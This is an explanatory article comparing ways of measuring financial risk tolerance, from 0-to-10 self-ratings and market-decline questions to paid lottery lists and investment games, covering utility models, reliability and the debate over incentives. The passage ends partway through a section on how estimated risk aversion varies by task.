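# Risk attitudes in simulated investment decisions: what people say and what they do

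## What is compared: questionnaires, stated intentions and simulated investments

Risk tolerance is the amount of uncertainty about returns that a person is willing to accept for a higher expected return. Financial advisers estimate it before they recommend a mix of stocks, bonds and cash. Economists and psychologists study it because it bears on saving, insurance and career choice. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers ask people about themselves, ask what they would do in an imagined situation, or watch what they choose when money is at stake. The results often disagree, which matters in practice. Dutch law, for instance, requires financial institutions to consider their customers' risk preferences but lets them choose the method. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey of risk preference measures and their relation to field behavior* that measured preferences differ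 substantially between banks that use different measures.

An investor might rate her willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 and say she would hold on to her stocks if they fell by 20%, but then put only 27 cents of the $3 an experimenter gives her into a gamble that pays off well on average. An adviser who relied on her rating would fill her portfolio with stocks, while one who relied on the 27 cents would keep most of her money in cash. Her responses can conflict without her lying or being confused, because each may be accurate about something different.

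### Asking people about themselves

A self-report is a person's answer to a question about their own attitude or likely behaviour. The best-known one comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) gives its wording. Respondents say whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or someone who tries to avoid them by ticking a box from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks"). Further questions use the same scale for driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, career and health. In 2004, only 72 of 22,019 respondents left the general question blank, and the most common answer was 5.

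The question mentions no amounts or odds, so it is quick to answer but hard to interpret. Bokern and colleagues cite research in which people explained what they had in mind when they answered. They thought of very different risks, mostly large ones such as investments, careers and relationships. The data therefore don't show whether someone who answered 8 was thinking about her job or her savings.

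Advisers use longer forms. The Mutual Fund Dealers Association of Canada drew up a sample form with seven items, which Engle-Warnick, Pulido and de Montaignac (2016) later compared with paid tasks in *A Comparison of Survey and Incentivized-Based Risk Attitude Elicitation*. The client names a goal for her portfolio, from safety to growth, and picks a description of herself, from very conservative to aggressive. She says how much of $10,000 she could bear to lose within twelve months (nothing, 3%, 10%, 20% or more) and whether possible losses or possible gains concern her more in a major decision. She also chooses among four charts of yearly returns and among four investments. The least risky investment brings either nothing or a gain of $200, and the riskiest brings either a loss of $2,000 or a gain of $2,500. This last item is a lottery choice without the payment, so a questionnaire can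 include the same kind of choice as a lottery task.

### Asking what they would do

The remaining item on the Canadian form asks what the client would do with an investment that has fallen by a stated amount. This decline question is also a self-report, but it concerns behaviour in one specified event. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2006), in *The Risk Preferences of Individual Investors*, quote a typical version from bank questionnaires. The client assumes that "over the last year your diversified portfolio of stocks declined by 20%" and says how she would react. The answers generally range from selling the stocks immediately to keeping the whole portfolio for at least another year. The bank combines her score with her answers about her time horizon and uses the total to recommend an allocation.

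The Canadian version is harsher. It reminds the client that North American markets lost over 30% between September and November 2008, then asks what she would do if an investment she owned lost as much in three months. She can sell all of it, sell a portion, hold, or buy more. Each answer includes a reason that is also a forecast, such as selling everything "to avoid further losses" or holding "in the hopes of higher future returns". The adviser therefore cannot tell whether a client who ticks "hold" is calm about losses or simply expects prices to recover. The loss is also hypothetical, and she may never have lived through one like it.

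### Watching what they choose

In a risk task, people in a lab choose between options that differ in risk, usually for real money. The simplest kind is a list of lottery choices. Dohmen and colleagues gave 450 German adults a table with twenty rows, each offering a choice between the same lottery, an even chance of €300 or nothing, and a sure sum that rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. A sensible player starts with the lottery and switches to the sure sum at some row, and the earlier she switches, the more she dislikes risk. A random draw picked one row, and each participant had a one-in-seven chance of being paid according to their choice in that row.

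Another list, by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, keeps the prizes fixed and varies the odds. The safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10, while the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100% down the list. A player who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier option at the fifth row. In a third design, the player chooses one of five lotteries with even odds. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) used €4 for sure, €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or nothing. Each step adds 50 cents to the average payoff and widens the spread. The choice is easy to understand, but it sorts people into only five groups.

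In the investment game, which Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced in 1997, the player divides a sum between cash and a gamble with known odds. Engle-Warnick and colleagues gave each participant $3 per round for nine rounds. Players had a 65% chance of losing whatever they put into the gamble and a 35% chance of earning a 250% return on it. The investor described above put 27 cents into this gamble.

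In other tasks, the risk grows as the player continues. In the balloon task, a player earns a little money with every pump and loses it all if the balloon bursts. Crosetto and Filippin paid 10 cents a pump and set the balloon to burst at some point in the first 100 pumps. When it bursts, the experimenter can't learn how many times the player wanted to pump. Their own bomb task avoids this problem because the player learns whether she has hit the bomb only after she stops. She collects up to 100 boxes at 20 cents each, and one of them hides the bomb. With k boxes, she has a (100 − k)/100 chance of keeping 0.2k euros, so the average payoff is highest at 50 boxes.

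In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards from a set of 32 that lie face down. According to *Jokers in the deck* (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026), she knows from the start how many points a gain card adds, how many a loss card subtracts and how many loss cards there are. She collects gains until she stops or turns over a loss card. With two loss cards, a gain of 30 points and a loss of 250, a player who wants only the highest average score aims to turn fourteen cards, because from the fifteenth on the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. *Event‐related potentials in response to feedback following risk‐taking* compares two versions of the task. In the "cold" version, the player names a number of cards in advance and gets no feedback until the end of the task. In the "hot" version, she turns the cards one at a time and sees a happy or a sad face after each. Both versions give her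 the same information about the deck and the points, but only in the hot version does she have to decide whether to continue during a winning run.

A simulated market comes closest to actual investing because the player invests over several periods and watches prices rise and fall. Unlike in a lottery with printed odds, the player has to form a view of where prices are going. Experimenters disagree about how much such realism matters. People often put more into the investment game when they review their results less frequently, but critics have argued that this finding holds only in highly artificial settings. In response, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion*, rebuilt the game with five more realistic features and tested it on 2,245 students.

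### From a choice to a number

Economists use a utility function, u(x), to measure risk aversion from such choices. It gives the value a person places on an amount of money x. They assume that the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If u is concave, it flattens as x grows, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. A possible gain then counts for less than an equal possible loss, and the person is risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. If u is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral and considers only the average payoff.

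The most common formula has one parameter, r, and goes by the name of constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r) if r is not 1, and u(x) = ln(x) if r = 1.

A player with r = 0 is risk-neutral, and one with r below 0 seeks risk. The higher r is, the more the player avoids risk. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff, so the German lottery of €300 or nothing is worth €75 to her, half its average payoff. She therefore switches to the sure sum at the row that offers €80.

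Now the investment game. The expected return on each dollar in the gamble is

0.65 × (−100%) + 0.35 × (+250%) = −65% + 87.5% = 22.5%.

A risk-neutral player therefore invests all $3. So does a risk-seeking one, and the game cannot tell them apart. A player with logarithmic utility (r = 1) over the stake alone chooses the share f that maximises

0.65 × ln(1 − f) + 0.35 × ln(1 + 2.5f).

The best share, f, is the one at which investing slightly more no longer helps, so 0.65/(1 − f) = 0.875/(1 + 2.5f). This gives f = 0.09, so she invests 9%, or 27 cents. The investor above therefore behaves exactly like someone with r = 1. Participants in the study by Engle-Warnick and colleagues took much more risk, investing about 52% on average, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.19.

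All this assumes that utility is defined over the stake alone, although players have other money. If the logarithmic player counts the rest of her money, she wants to put 9% of the total in the gamble, so she invests the whole $3 once that total passes $33.34. So the same person with the same utility function invests 27 cents or all $3, depending on what she counts as her wealth. The households in the Canadian experiment had an average net worth of $213,000. To explain a 27-cent investment at that level of wealth, the formula needs an r of about 67,000, and someone with such an r would refuse a coin flip that might cost her $3 even if the other side paid $1 million.

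Bokern and colleagues note that several studies support the narrower assumption, which economists call narrow bracketing, that people seem to treat the experimenter's money as separate from the rest of their wealth. The 9% calculation is therefore defensible as a description of behaviour in the lab. It is a doubtful guide to what she should do with her retirement savings, because they are most of what she has and she presumably does not treat them as separate in this way.

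### How to tell whether two measures agree

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures are related. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same people the same question twice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) does so with the US Survey of Consumer Finances, whose respondents choose among four levels, from taking substantial financial risks to taking none. Among 3,712 households in which the same person answered in 2007 and 2009, the two answers correlated at 0.47, and 41% of respondents chose a different level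 the second time. Some of this change is random error, but some must be real, since the financial crisis fell between the interviews. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used a statistical model to separate random error from gradual change across 358 measures. They estimated average reliability at 0.61 for self-reports of willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

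Convergent validity is how closely different measures of supposedly the same thing agree. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that two such measures should correlate at 0.5 or more. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less between self-reports and tasks. These measures are too noisy to correlate strongly even if they do capture the same thing.

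Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts behaviour outside the measurement, such as whether a person owns stocks. This is the most important property of a measure for an adviser. A measure can be reliable, giving nearly the same result each time, and still predict behaviour poorly.

### What else can move the answer

Risk tolerance is the willingness to take risks, while risk capacity is the ability to bear losses, which depends on income, savings, debts and the years left to recover. A retiree with a small pension may enjoy a gamble she cannot afford, and a rich heir may hate one that would barely reduce their wealth. An adviser needs to know both, and Dutch pension rules list them separately, as Bokern and colleagues point out.

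Beliefs about returns are distinct from risk attitudes, but they also affect investment choices. Someone who thinks stocks are about to crash will hold few of them, however willing she is to take risks. Dohmen and colleagues raise this problem for their own 0-to-10 question, because a person who sees the world as dangerous may call herself unwilling to take risks. Stating the odds removes the problem in a lottery, but it returns in a simulated market. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) addresses it in an experiment on AI systems rather than people. The model looks at price histories, rates the riskiness of the market from 0 to 100, and divides a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. The experiment measures risk attitude by how the division relates to the rating, so two investors who give the same rating but divide the money differently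 have different attitudes.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and it can produce the same caution as a concave utility function. In the investment game, a player whose utility is otherwise linear keeps all her money in cash if she weighs losses more than 1.35 times as heavily as gains (0.875 divided by 0.65). Veld and Veld-Merkoulova cite estimates of about two for this ratio. A low investment may therefore reflect a dislike of losing rather than of uncertainty, and we can't tell which from one decision. Crosetto and Filippin think that some tasks provoke loss aversion more than others. The investment game gives the player a starting sum she could keep, which encourages her to see anything less as a loss, whereas the bomb task offers no sure amount.

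What counts as a loss also depends on the benchmark an investor uses. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova asked members of a Dutch household panel which benchmark mattered most to them, and 59% of investors named the sum they had originally put in, against 7% for the market return. But when the same investors chose between hypothetical funds, the choices of 40% fitted the market return and those of 29% fitted the original sum. When the researchers multiplied the amounts by twenty, the two shares were almost equal. Neither version involved real money, so even hypothetical choices can contradict what people say about themselves.

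### Three views of the disagreement

One view is that self-reports capture a stable trait. A person who rates herself draws on years of decisions, and a few lottery choices on one afternoon are a poor substitute. On this view, the investor's self-rating of 8 is accurate, and the 27 cents are mostly noise or a reaction to an odd game.

Many economists think the opposite, that paid choices reveal the real preference. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* gives their reasoning: a survey respondent can misrepresent herself without losing money, whereas in a paid task she can show caution only by giving up expected earnings. On this view, her survey answer of 8 describes how she would like to see herself.

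A third view is that risk-taking depends on the situation, so there would be no single number for the adviser to find. The investor may take risks in her career, feel relaxed about an imagined market fall and be careful with an experimenter's $3, and she may behave differently again after a real crash.

These views make different predictions that evidence can test. If there is one trait and the tasks measure it badly, correcting for measurement error should bring self-reports and choices much closer together, but if the situation matters most, a large gap should remain. If supporters of self-reports are right, ratings should also predict stock ownership better than lottery choices do. Supporters of paid tasks would expect the reverse.

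The three views disagree most about how to interpret change. Suppose an investor says she would hold her investments if the market fell by 20%, but sells when it does. Someone who trusts choices made with money at stake takes the sale as her preference and her earlier answer as mere talk. Someone who believes risk tolerance is a stable trait calls the sale a lapse, or says that she is as tolerant of risk as before but now expects lower returns. On the situational view, she meant what she said, but the falling market changed how much risk she was willing to take.

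## The case for asking people about their risk tolerance

Economists tend to distrust the 0-to-10 question because respondents lose nothing by answering falsely. Its defenders think investors know things about themselves that no experimenter can learn in an afternoon. In a 2017 press release on idw, a German science news service, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development called risk preference "a personality characteristic in its own right". *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) more cautiously describes it as a "moderately stable, general psychological trait", at least when it is measured by self-report.

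A trait in this sense is a characteristic, like extraversion, on which people rank in roughly the same order over time and in different situations. If risk tolerance is a trait, people's ratings of their own risk tolerance should predict what they do and stay fairly stable over the years. People who rate themselves as more willing to take risks with money should also tend to rate themselves as more willing to take risks with their health or work.

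### Ratings, lotteries and share ownership

Dohmen and colleagues compared answers to the general question with the paid lottery choices of their 450 German adults. People who gave higher ratings held out for larger sure sums before they gave up the lottery. The link remained significant at the 1% level after the researchers controlled for sex, age, height and many other characteristics. People gave their rating at question 19 of a long interview and reached the lotteries after question 104, more than twenty minutes later, so few would have remembered their rating well enough to match their choices to it. Because the lottery had known odds, the link can't simply come from some people seeing the world as more dangerous than others do.

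A statistically significant correlation can still be weak, however. In a sample of 450, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to reach the 1% level, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The experiment shows that ratings are related to paid choices, but not that one can substitute for the other.

The evidence from everyday behaviour is more useful to an adviser. In the main survey, Dohmen and colleagues compared the general question with questions about particular areas of life, and found that answers to the general question predicted whether a household held stocks and whether a person was self-employed, smoked or played sports, even among people with similar incomes and wealth. People who rated themselves one standard deviation higher (about 2.4 points) were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold stocks.

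Each specific question predicted behaviour in its own domain better than the general question did. A one-standard-deviation rise in willingness to take financial risks went with a 34% higher probability of holding stocks, relative to the average. For willingness to take career risks, the probability of being self-employed was 43% higher, and for health risks, the probability of smoking was 20% higher. The survey also asked how much of €100,000 people would put into an asset that was equally likely to double or to halve. Their answers predicted stock ownership but neither self-employment nor smoking. Someone who wants to know about a client's investments should therefore ask about financial risk, and use the general question if a single question has to cover everything.

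### One factor behind many questions

Answers to the six German questions correlated with one another at about 0.5, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of their variation. A trait would produce this pattern, but the six questions are nearly identical apart from the area of life they mention. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing a much broader set of 39 measures. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes and tendencies, including scales for impulsivity and thrill-seeking. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as drinking, smoking or gambling. The other nine came from risk tasks, including the balloon task, the Columbia Card Task and several kinds of lottery.

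To look for a common factor, they fitted a model that splits each score into parts:

score = a × R + b × F + remainder.

R is a general factor that can affect all 39 measures, and F is a narrower factor, such as financial or recreational risk-taking, that affects only some of them. The weights a and b differ between measures. If R is general risk tolerance, a should be well above zero for every measure, including the tasks.

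The link to the general factor, R, was sizeable for many of the self-reports and several of the frequency measures but near zero for the tasks, so R reflects what people report about themselves. The model explained 31% of the variation in the scores, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models in intelligence research explain about 50%. When Frey and colleagues kept only the measures that fitted best, the explained share rose to 53%, but none of the thirteen remaining measures was a task.

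Bagaïni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a far larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 579,114 respondents, most of whom completed only a few of the 358 measures. The table shows the average correlations from the meta-analysis beside those from Basel and Berlin.

| Measures compared | Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness with self-rated willingness | 0.20 | 0.41 |
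| Reported frequency with reported frequency | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Task with task | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-rated willingness with reported frequency | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-rated willingness with task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Reported frequency with task | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

Ratings agree with one another best in both columns, which supports the trait view. The fourth row fits that view less well, because people's stated willingness to take risks is only weakly related to how often they say they take them. This is partly because people differ in opportunity, since someone without a car can't drive recklessly. A heavy smoker may also be addicted rather than bold. Measures agreed more when they concerned the same area of life. Even so, Bagaïni and colleagues conclude that the low agreement casts doubt on whether the measures capture the same thing. Rui Mata co-authored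 both studies, so one of the researchers raising this doubt also argued for a trait.

### How long a rating lasts

The evidence on stability is better. Frey and colleagues retested 109 of their participants after six months. The correlation between earlier and later scores averaged 0.68 for self-reports and 0.46 for tasks, and was 0.85 for the general factor. Mata and colleagues estimated that the correlation after five years was around 0.5 for self-reports and around 0.2 for lottery choices, though the lottery figure is very uncertain. For self-reports, it hardly fell further over ten years. Over a decade, the correlation is about 0.6 for the main personality traits and 0.35 to 0.4 for life satisfaction and mood.

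These correlations measure how consistently people rank in risk tolerance relative to one another. Everyone can become more cautious with age, as people on average do, without changing that ranking. The rating in an adviser's file may therefore be out of date even if the client's rank has not changed.

Reliability also varied by area of life, sometimes widely. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of reported frequency at 0.60, almost the same as for self-rated willingness, but it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Ratings of willingness ranged only from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for recreation, and tasks from 0.21 for insurance choices to 0.33 for investment choices. So even the most reliable kind of task was much less reliable than the least reliable kind of rating.

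Ratings are more stable in middle age than among the young or the old, as with other personality traits. Task results show no such pattern. Measures that combined several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, so an adviser has reason not to rely on one question, however good it is.

### How people arrive at a number

The general question works despite being vague. Researchers studied how people interpret it by putting it to 3,493 people in two German surveys in 2017 and 2018, then asking what they had been thinking of. Most said they had thought of their own experiences and behaviour, and only a minority said they had compared themselves with other people. Among respondents whose explanations named recognisable risks, 53% clearly wrote about risks they had taken and 2% about risks they had avoided.

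People mentioned gambling, the closest thing in ordinary life to a laboratory lottery, far less often than careers, relationships and investments, and those who did mention it regretted it more often than people regretted other risks. If people judge their own risk tolerance by these other kinds of risk, it is not surprising that a rating of 8 doesn't match a bet of 27 cents. The investor may have been thinking of the time she quit her job, while the experimenter was observing what she did with $3.

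The researchers then tested whether outsiders could infer the ratings from these recollections. Nine readers saw only the written explanations, typically about ten words long, and guessed the rating each writer had given, with three readers per text. A text in the style of those they rated lowest mentions fixed-rate loans and a visit to a new restaurant, while one in the style of those they rated highest mentions races on the motorway and a trip abroad without money. The readers' average guess correlated with the actual rating at 0.27. The correlation was 0.45 when they were most confident and 0.06 when they said they were guessing. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only 7% of the variation, but the readers had very little text to judge from. The readers, all between 23 and 36, did equally well with writers much older than themselves.

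This makes it hard to dismiss ratings as idle talk, with two reservations. People explained their number after giving it, so some may have picked memories to suit it. And if people rate themselves by looking back at what they have done, some of the predictions in the German survey are less impressive than they look. A woman who owns stocks may call herself willing to take financial risks because she owns them. Her rating would then describe her past, and it might also predict her future behavior well, but a survey that records the rating and the stock ownership in the same year can't show that it does.

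The same account suggests that the decline question is less reliable than the general one, because an investor who has never lived through a crash has to imagine how she would react rather than rely on memory.

### Answers cost nothing

The standard reply to the cheap-talk objection is that respondents in an anonymous survey have little reason to lie. That is true of the German panel, but not of someone applying to manage a fund, or of a client who has already decided to buy a risky product and knows which answers will get it approved.

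Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, make a more serious version of the objection that doesn't depend on anyone lying. They combined eight datasets covering about 13,000 participants, who had both rated themselves and made paid choices on risk, patience, altruism and three other preferences. Ratings and choices correlated only weakly, even after a correction for random error. Ratings of risk tolerance even correlated more strongly with people's generosity in a paid altruism task than with their choices between paid risks. Residents of the Upper Midwest of the United States looked very cautious in their ratings but relatively bold in their choices.

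Chapman and colleagues also attack the logic of validating a rating against a lottery. Suppose the two correlate at ρ, and the lottery choice correlates with income at c. The correlation between the rating and income can then lie anywhere between

ρc − √((1 − ρ²)(1 − c²)) and ρc + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − c²)).

With ρ = 0.9, far higher than anyone has found, and c = 0.22, the range runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so richer people could be more willing to take risks by one measure and less willing by the other. With ρ = 0.1, the formula rules out almost nothing. In the data, the links between ratings and things like income and education were nearly the same whether or not the researchers took paid choices into account, so the paid choices did not capture whatever produced those links.

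This is a strong argument against using a rating as a cheap substitute for a lottery, as many economists have done. It is a weaker argument against the trait view, because Chapman and colleagues use paid choices as the benchmark, and Frey and colleagues dispute that benchmark. But defenders of self-reports who think lotteries measure risk tolerance badly can't also cite agreement with lotteries as proof that ratings measure it well. Their better defence rests on stability and on behaviour outside the lab, which means they can no longer use the 450-person experiment as their main support.

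### One person's 8 may be another's 6

An adviser who turns ratings into portfolios assumes that two clients who both answer 8 have the same risk tolerance. Chapman and colleagues found that many people default to 0, 5 or 10, and that people with lower cognitive ability do so far more often. Since cognitive ability also affects income, this habit alone could create a link between ratings and income that has nothing to do with risk. They also saw signs of cultural differences in how American and British respondents understand the questions.

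How much this distorts results is unclear. In their data, people with higher cognitive ability rated themselves as less tolerant of risk. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found the opposite in two other large datasets, where people with better working memory and numeracy reported slightly more risk tolerance. They describe this link as small but consistent for self-reports, whereas for tasks it varied widely with the design and averaged zero. At least one of the two patterns must depend on who answered or how researchers asked.

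The written explanations suggest that people share at least part of their understanding of the scale. Readers could guess the writers' ratings from these explanations, and they did no worse when the writer differed from them in age or sex. But readers could tell a bold writer from a timid one without knowing whether two bold writers mean the same thing by an 8.

Self-ratings are also hard to compare over time. A woman who rates herself 5 at thirty and 5 at seventy may have become much more cautious, but be comparing herself with more cautious friends. Mata and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a satisfactory response" to the suggestion that people shift their reference points as they age. They propose asking people to compare themselves with others of their own age, which would at least fix the benchmark. An adviser would still lack the absolute measure she needs, because a portfolio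 falls by the same amount however cautious the client's peers are.

### Questions that resemble one another

Perhaps self-reports agree with one another only because they are all self-reports. Someone who likes to tick high boxes or wants to appear daring will do so on every scale. The wording of the questions may be enough by itself to produce the agreement. *semanticfa* (2026) describes research from 2014 on surveys of behaviour in organisations, in which the similarity in meaning between pairs of questions accounted for 47% to 79% of the variation in how strongly the answers correlated. Wulff and Mata report that a computer representation of the wording predicted which of 459 psychological measures, with more than 4,000 questions in total, would correlate.

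Neither result concerns risk questionnaires alone, and both could occur even if everyone answers accurately. Questions about the same thing tend to use similar words, so similarly worded questions should get similar answers. Still, a general factor that appears in questionnaires but not in tasks is what we would expect if the objection were right.

Frey and colleagues considered a narrow form of this objection. Their participants answered all the attitude questions in one block, which might have inflated the agreement between answers. They point out that participants also did the tasks in one block, yet the task results didn't agree, and that grouping the questions can't explain why ratings stayed stable over six months. This addresses the order of the questions but not their format. Eight tasks with different rules and screens have much less in common than a series of rating scales, and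 a habit of choosing high ratings could easily last six months.

Their other reply is stronger because it draws on descriptions by other people. In research on impulsivity, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while their results in tasks correlated with the others' descriptions at about 0.1. A friend doesn't share the respondent's habits in using a rating scale, but may share her opinion of herself after hearing it often. Impulsivity is also not the same as risk tolerance. Still, this is the best evidence so far that the ratings reflect something real.

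Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people about nineteen everyday risky behaviours. General risk preference predicted total risk-taking when it was the only predictor. Once the researchers added impulsivity, thrill-seeking and other characteristics, it no longer helped, and impulsivity was the strongest predictor. Frey and colleagues had counted impulsivity and thrill-seeking scales among their measures of risk preference, and Mata and colleagues suspect that the different names mostly describe one trait. If so, the Asp and Frey studies may not conflict. But an adviser still has reason to distinguish impulsivity from risk tolerance. A client who scores high because she acts without thinking has not agreed to accept more uncertainty for a higher return, and she may be the first to sell.

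Behaviour in this last study was self-reported, as in the German survey, although people can report whether they own stocks without having to rate themselves on a scale. To avoid relying on self-reports for both risk tolerance and behaviour, researchers would have to compare ratings with records kept by someone else. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest records of stock portfolios, hospital visits and arrests. Few researchers have compared either ratings or task results with such records.

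## The case for observing choices with money at stake

Economists who prefer paid choices to ratings appeal to revealed preference, the idea that a person shows what she wants by what she picks when she has to live with the result. They argue that payment discourages false answers because these can cost her money, and that stating the odds keeps her own forecasts from affecting the choice. The choice also yields a value of the risk-aversion parameter r, which an adviser can use to calculate a portfolio, whereas a rating such as 8 can't be used that way. If this works as intended, an adviser should learn more from a few minutes of paid choices than from a page of questions.

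### How much a false answer costs

Only one row of a lottery list, drawn at random, counts for payment. If a player picks the option she likes less in some row, she may end up with that option and gains nothing in the other rows, so she does best to answer every row honestly.

The penalty for a false answer is small, though. In the fifth row of Holt and Laury's list, the safer option pays $1.80 on average and the riskier one $1.975. A risk-neutral player who takes the safer option there gives up 17.5 cents, and only if the experimenter draws that row out of ten, so her mistake costs less than 2 cents on average. If she doesn't switch to the riskier option until the eighth row, which would make her look clearly risk-averse, she loses only about 15 cents on average.

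In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. At the highest stakes, the safer option paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one $346.50 or $9. People became sharply more cautious when the large sums were real, but chose much as they had at lower stakes when the sums were hypothetical. This is the best evidence that people don't know, or don't say, how they would act with serious money at stake. Their 2001 commentary, *Varying the scale of financial incentives under real and hypothetical conditions*, had already argued against relying on large hypothetical payoffs, which other researchers defended as realistic and affordable.

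The design was flawed because nearly all participants made the low-stakes choice first, then the large hypothetical one, then the large real one. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out that some of the extra caution could have come from having done the task before. Holt and Laury collected new data without the fixed order for their reply, which has the same title, and people were still more cautious when large payoffs were real.

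Payment may matter most for losses. Laury reports that more than half of the people who avoided risk when they stood to gain took risks to escape a hypothetical loss. With real cash, the most common pattern was to avoid risk for both gains and losses. This is a reason for caution about the decline question, which asks about an imaginary loss. Holding a fallen stock is partly a gamble on getting the money back, and people may be more willing to take that gamble when the loss is imaginary.

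### Paying 1,480 people, or not

Few experiments can offer prizes of $346.50. Researchers in Innsbruck and Frankfurt tested whether real winnings change people's choices at the stakes experimenters normally use. In spring 2020, 821 clients of a large German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students completed four tasks online: the Holt–Laury list, the investment game, a choice among six gambles with even odds, and four choices between a gamble and a sure sum that rose or fell depending on the previous answer. Everyone received a fixed fee. A randomly chosen group also received their winnings from one task, while the others knew that their winnings were imaginary.

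Payment made no significant difference to average risk-taking in ten of twelve comparisons, which covered four tasks in each of three groups. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentivization in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, a project summary by the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE, reports no systematic difference overall. Both exceptions occurred in the Holt–Laury list, where students and professionals took slightly less risk when playing for money. The gap in each group was 0.27 of a standard deviation, or less than half a row of the list.

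Neither exception would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for running twelve tests. But both are in the direction Holt and Laury would expect, and both occurred in the task they designed, so a small real effect is plausible. The effect did not reappear when 213 of the students repeated the tasks six months later under the opposite payment rule. The experiment could also have missed modest effects among the professionals, since it had a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.42 of a standard deviation.

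Payment didn't make people more careful either. They took about as long to choose with payment as without it, and just as many contradicted themselves in the Holt–Laury list by switching back and forth. Each person's choices were also no more consistent across the four tasks. This last result weakens the argument from incentives most, because if payment brought out a preference that doesn't show in what people say, a person's paid choices should agree with one another better than their unpaid ones.

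Defenders of payment reply that hypothetical stakes can bias results even when average choices match those made for real money. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) argues that comparing averages does not identify the biases that matter in most modern experiments. Experimenters usually want to know how a change in conditions alters behaviour, and hypothetical stakes could distort that effect without changing the average. The data in *Bias and brains* illustrate the general problem. Average risk aversion was about the same with real and hypothetical choices, but people with higher cognitive ability were less risk-averse only when the choices were hypothetical. A researcher who used only hypothetical choices would have reported a link between cognitive ability and risk tolerance that disappears when money is at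 stake.

Payment can matter, especially for large sums and for losses. But the tasks researchers use involve only a few euros, and at that level unpaid versions give nearly the same results. An adviser using such a task with a client could therefore skip the payment, but she could then no longer claim that the money at stake makes the task more trustworthy than a questionnaire.

### Stated odds and a value for r

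Telling players the odds separates their preferences from their beliefs only if they use those odds. An economist tested whether people do by having 403 members of an online panel move a slider to choose among gambles that all paid £4 on average. The gambles ranged from a 5% chance of £80 to a 95% chance of £4.21. Anyone who is even slightly risk-averse should choose the 95% end, because it reduces the spread without lowering the average payout. Only 20% did, even though the economist counted any choice from 86% up as correct. Among those classed as risk-averse on the Holt–Laury list, 21% did. When the stakes were five times as high, 32% of all participants chose the safe end.

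In a second experiment with 400 people, those who were better with numbers did better on most of the sliders. So some of what looks like a taste for risk in such tasks is probably confusion. The investment game is simpler than these sliders, but players also have to pick a point on a range rather than choose between two options.

The promise of a usable r is easier to check. A standard formula in finance, which ignores wages and assumes that r is the same at every level of wealth, gives the share of wealth to hold in stocks:

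share = (expected return on stocks − return on cash) / (r × variance of stock returns).

Suppose stocks return 5 percentage points more than cash and have a standard deviation of 18%. The variance is then 0.0324, and the share is 1.54/r. A client with r = 2 should hold 77% of her wealth in stocks, and one with r = 4 should hold 39%.

But r depends on the task. In *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) gave each of 1,122 members of a representative Dutch panel one of five measures. One was the 0-to-10 rating, in a general and a financial version. The others were paid tasks: the investment game, a choice among six lotteries, the Holt–Laury list, and a more complex pair of lists that separates the curvature of utility from the way people distort probabilities. Converted to the formula used here, the average r was 0.31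 for the pair of lists, 0.44 for the investment game, 0.57 for the Holt–Laury list and 2.25 for the six lotteries, where 43% of players chose the riskless option.

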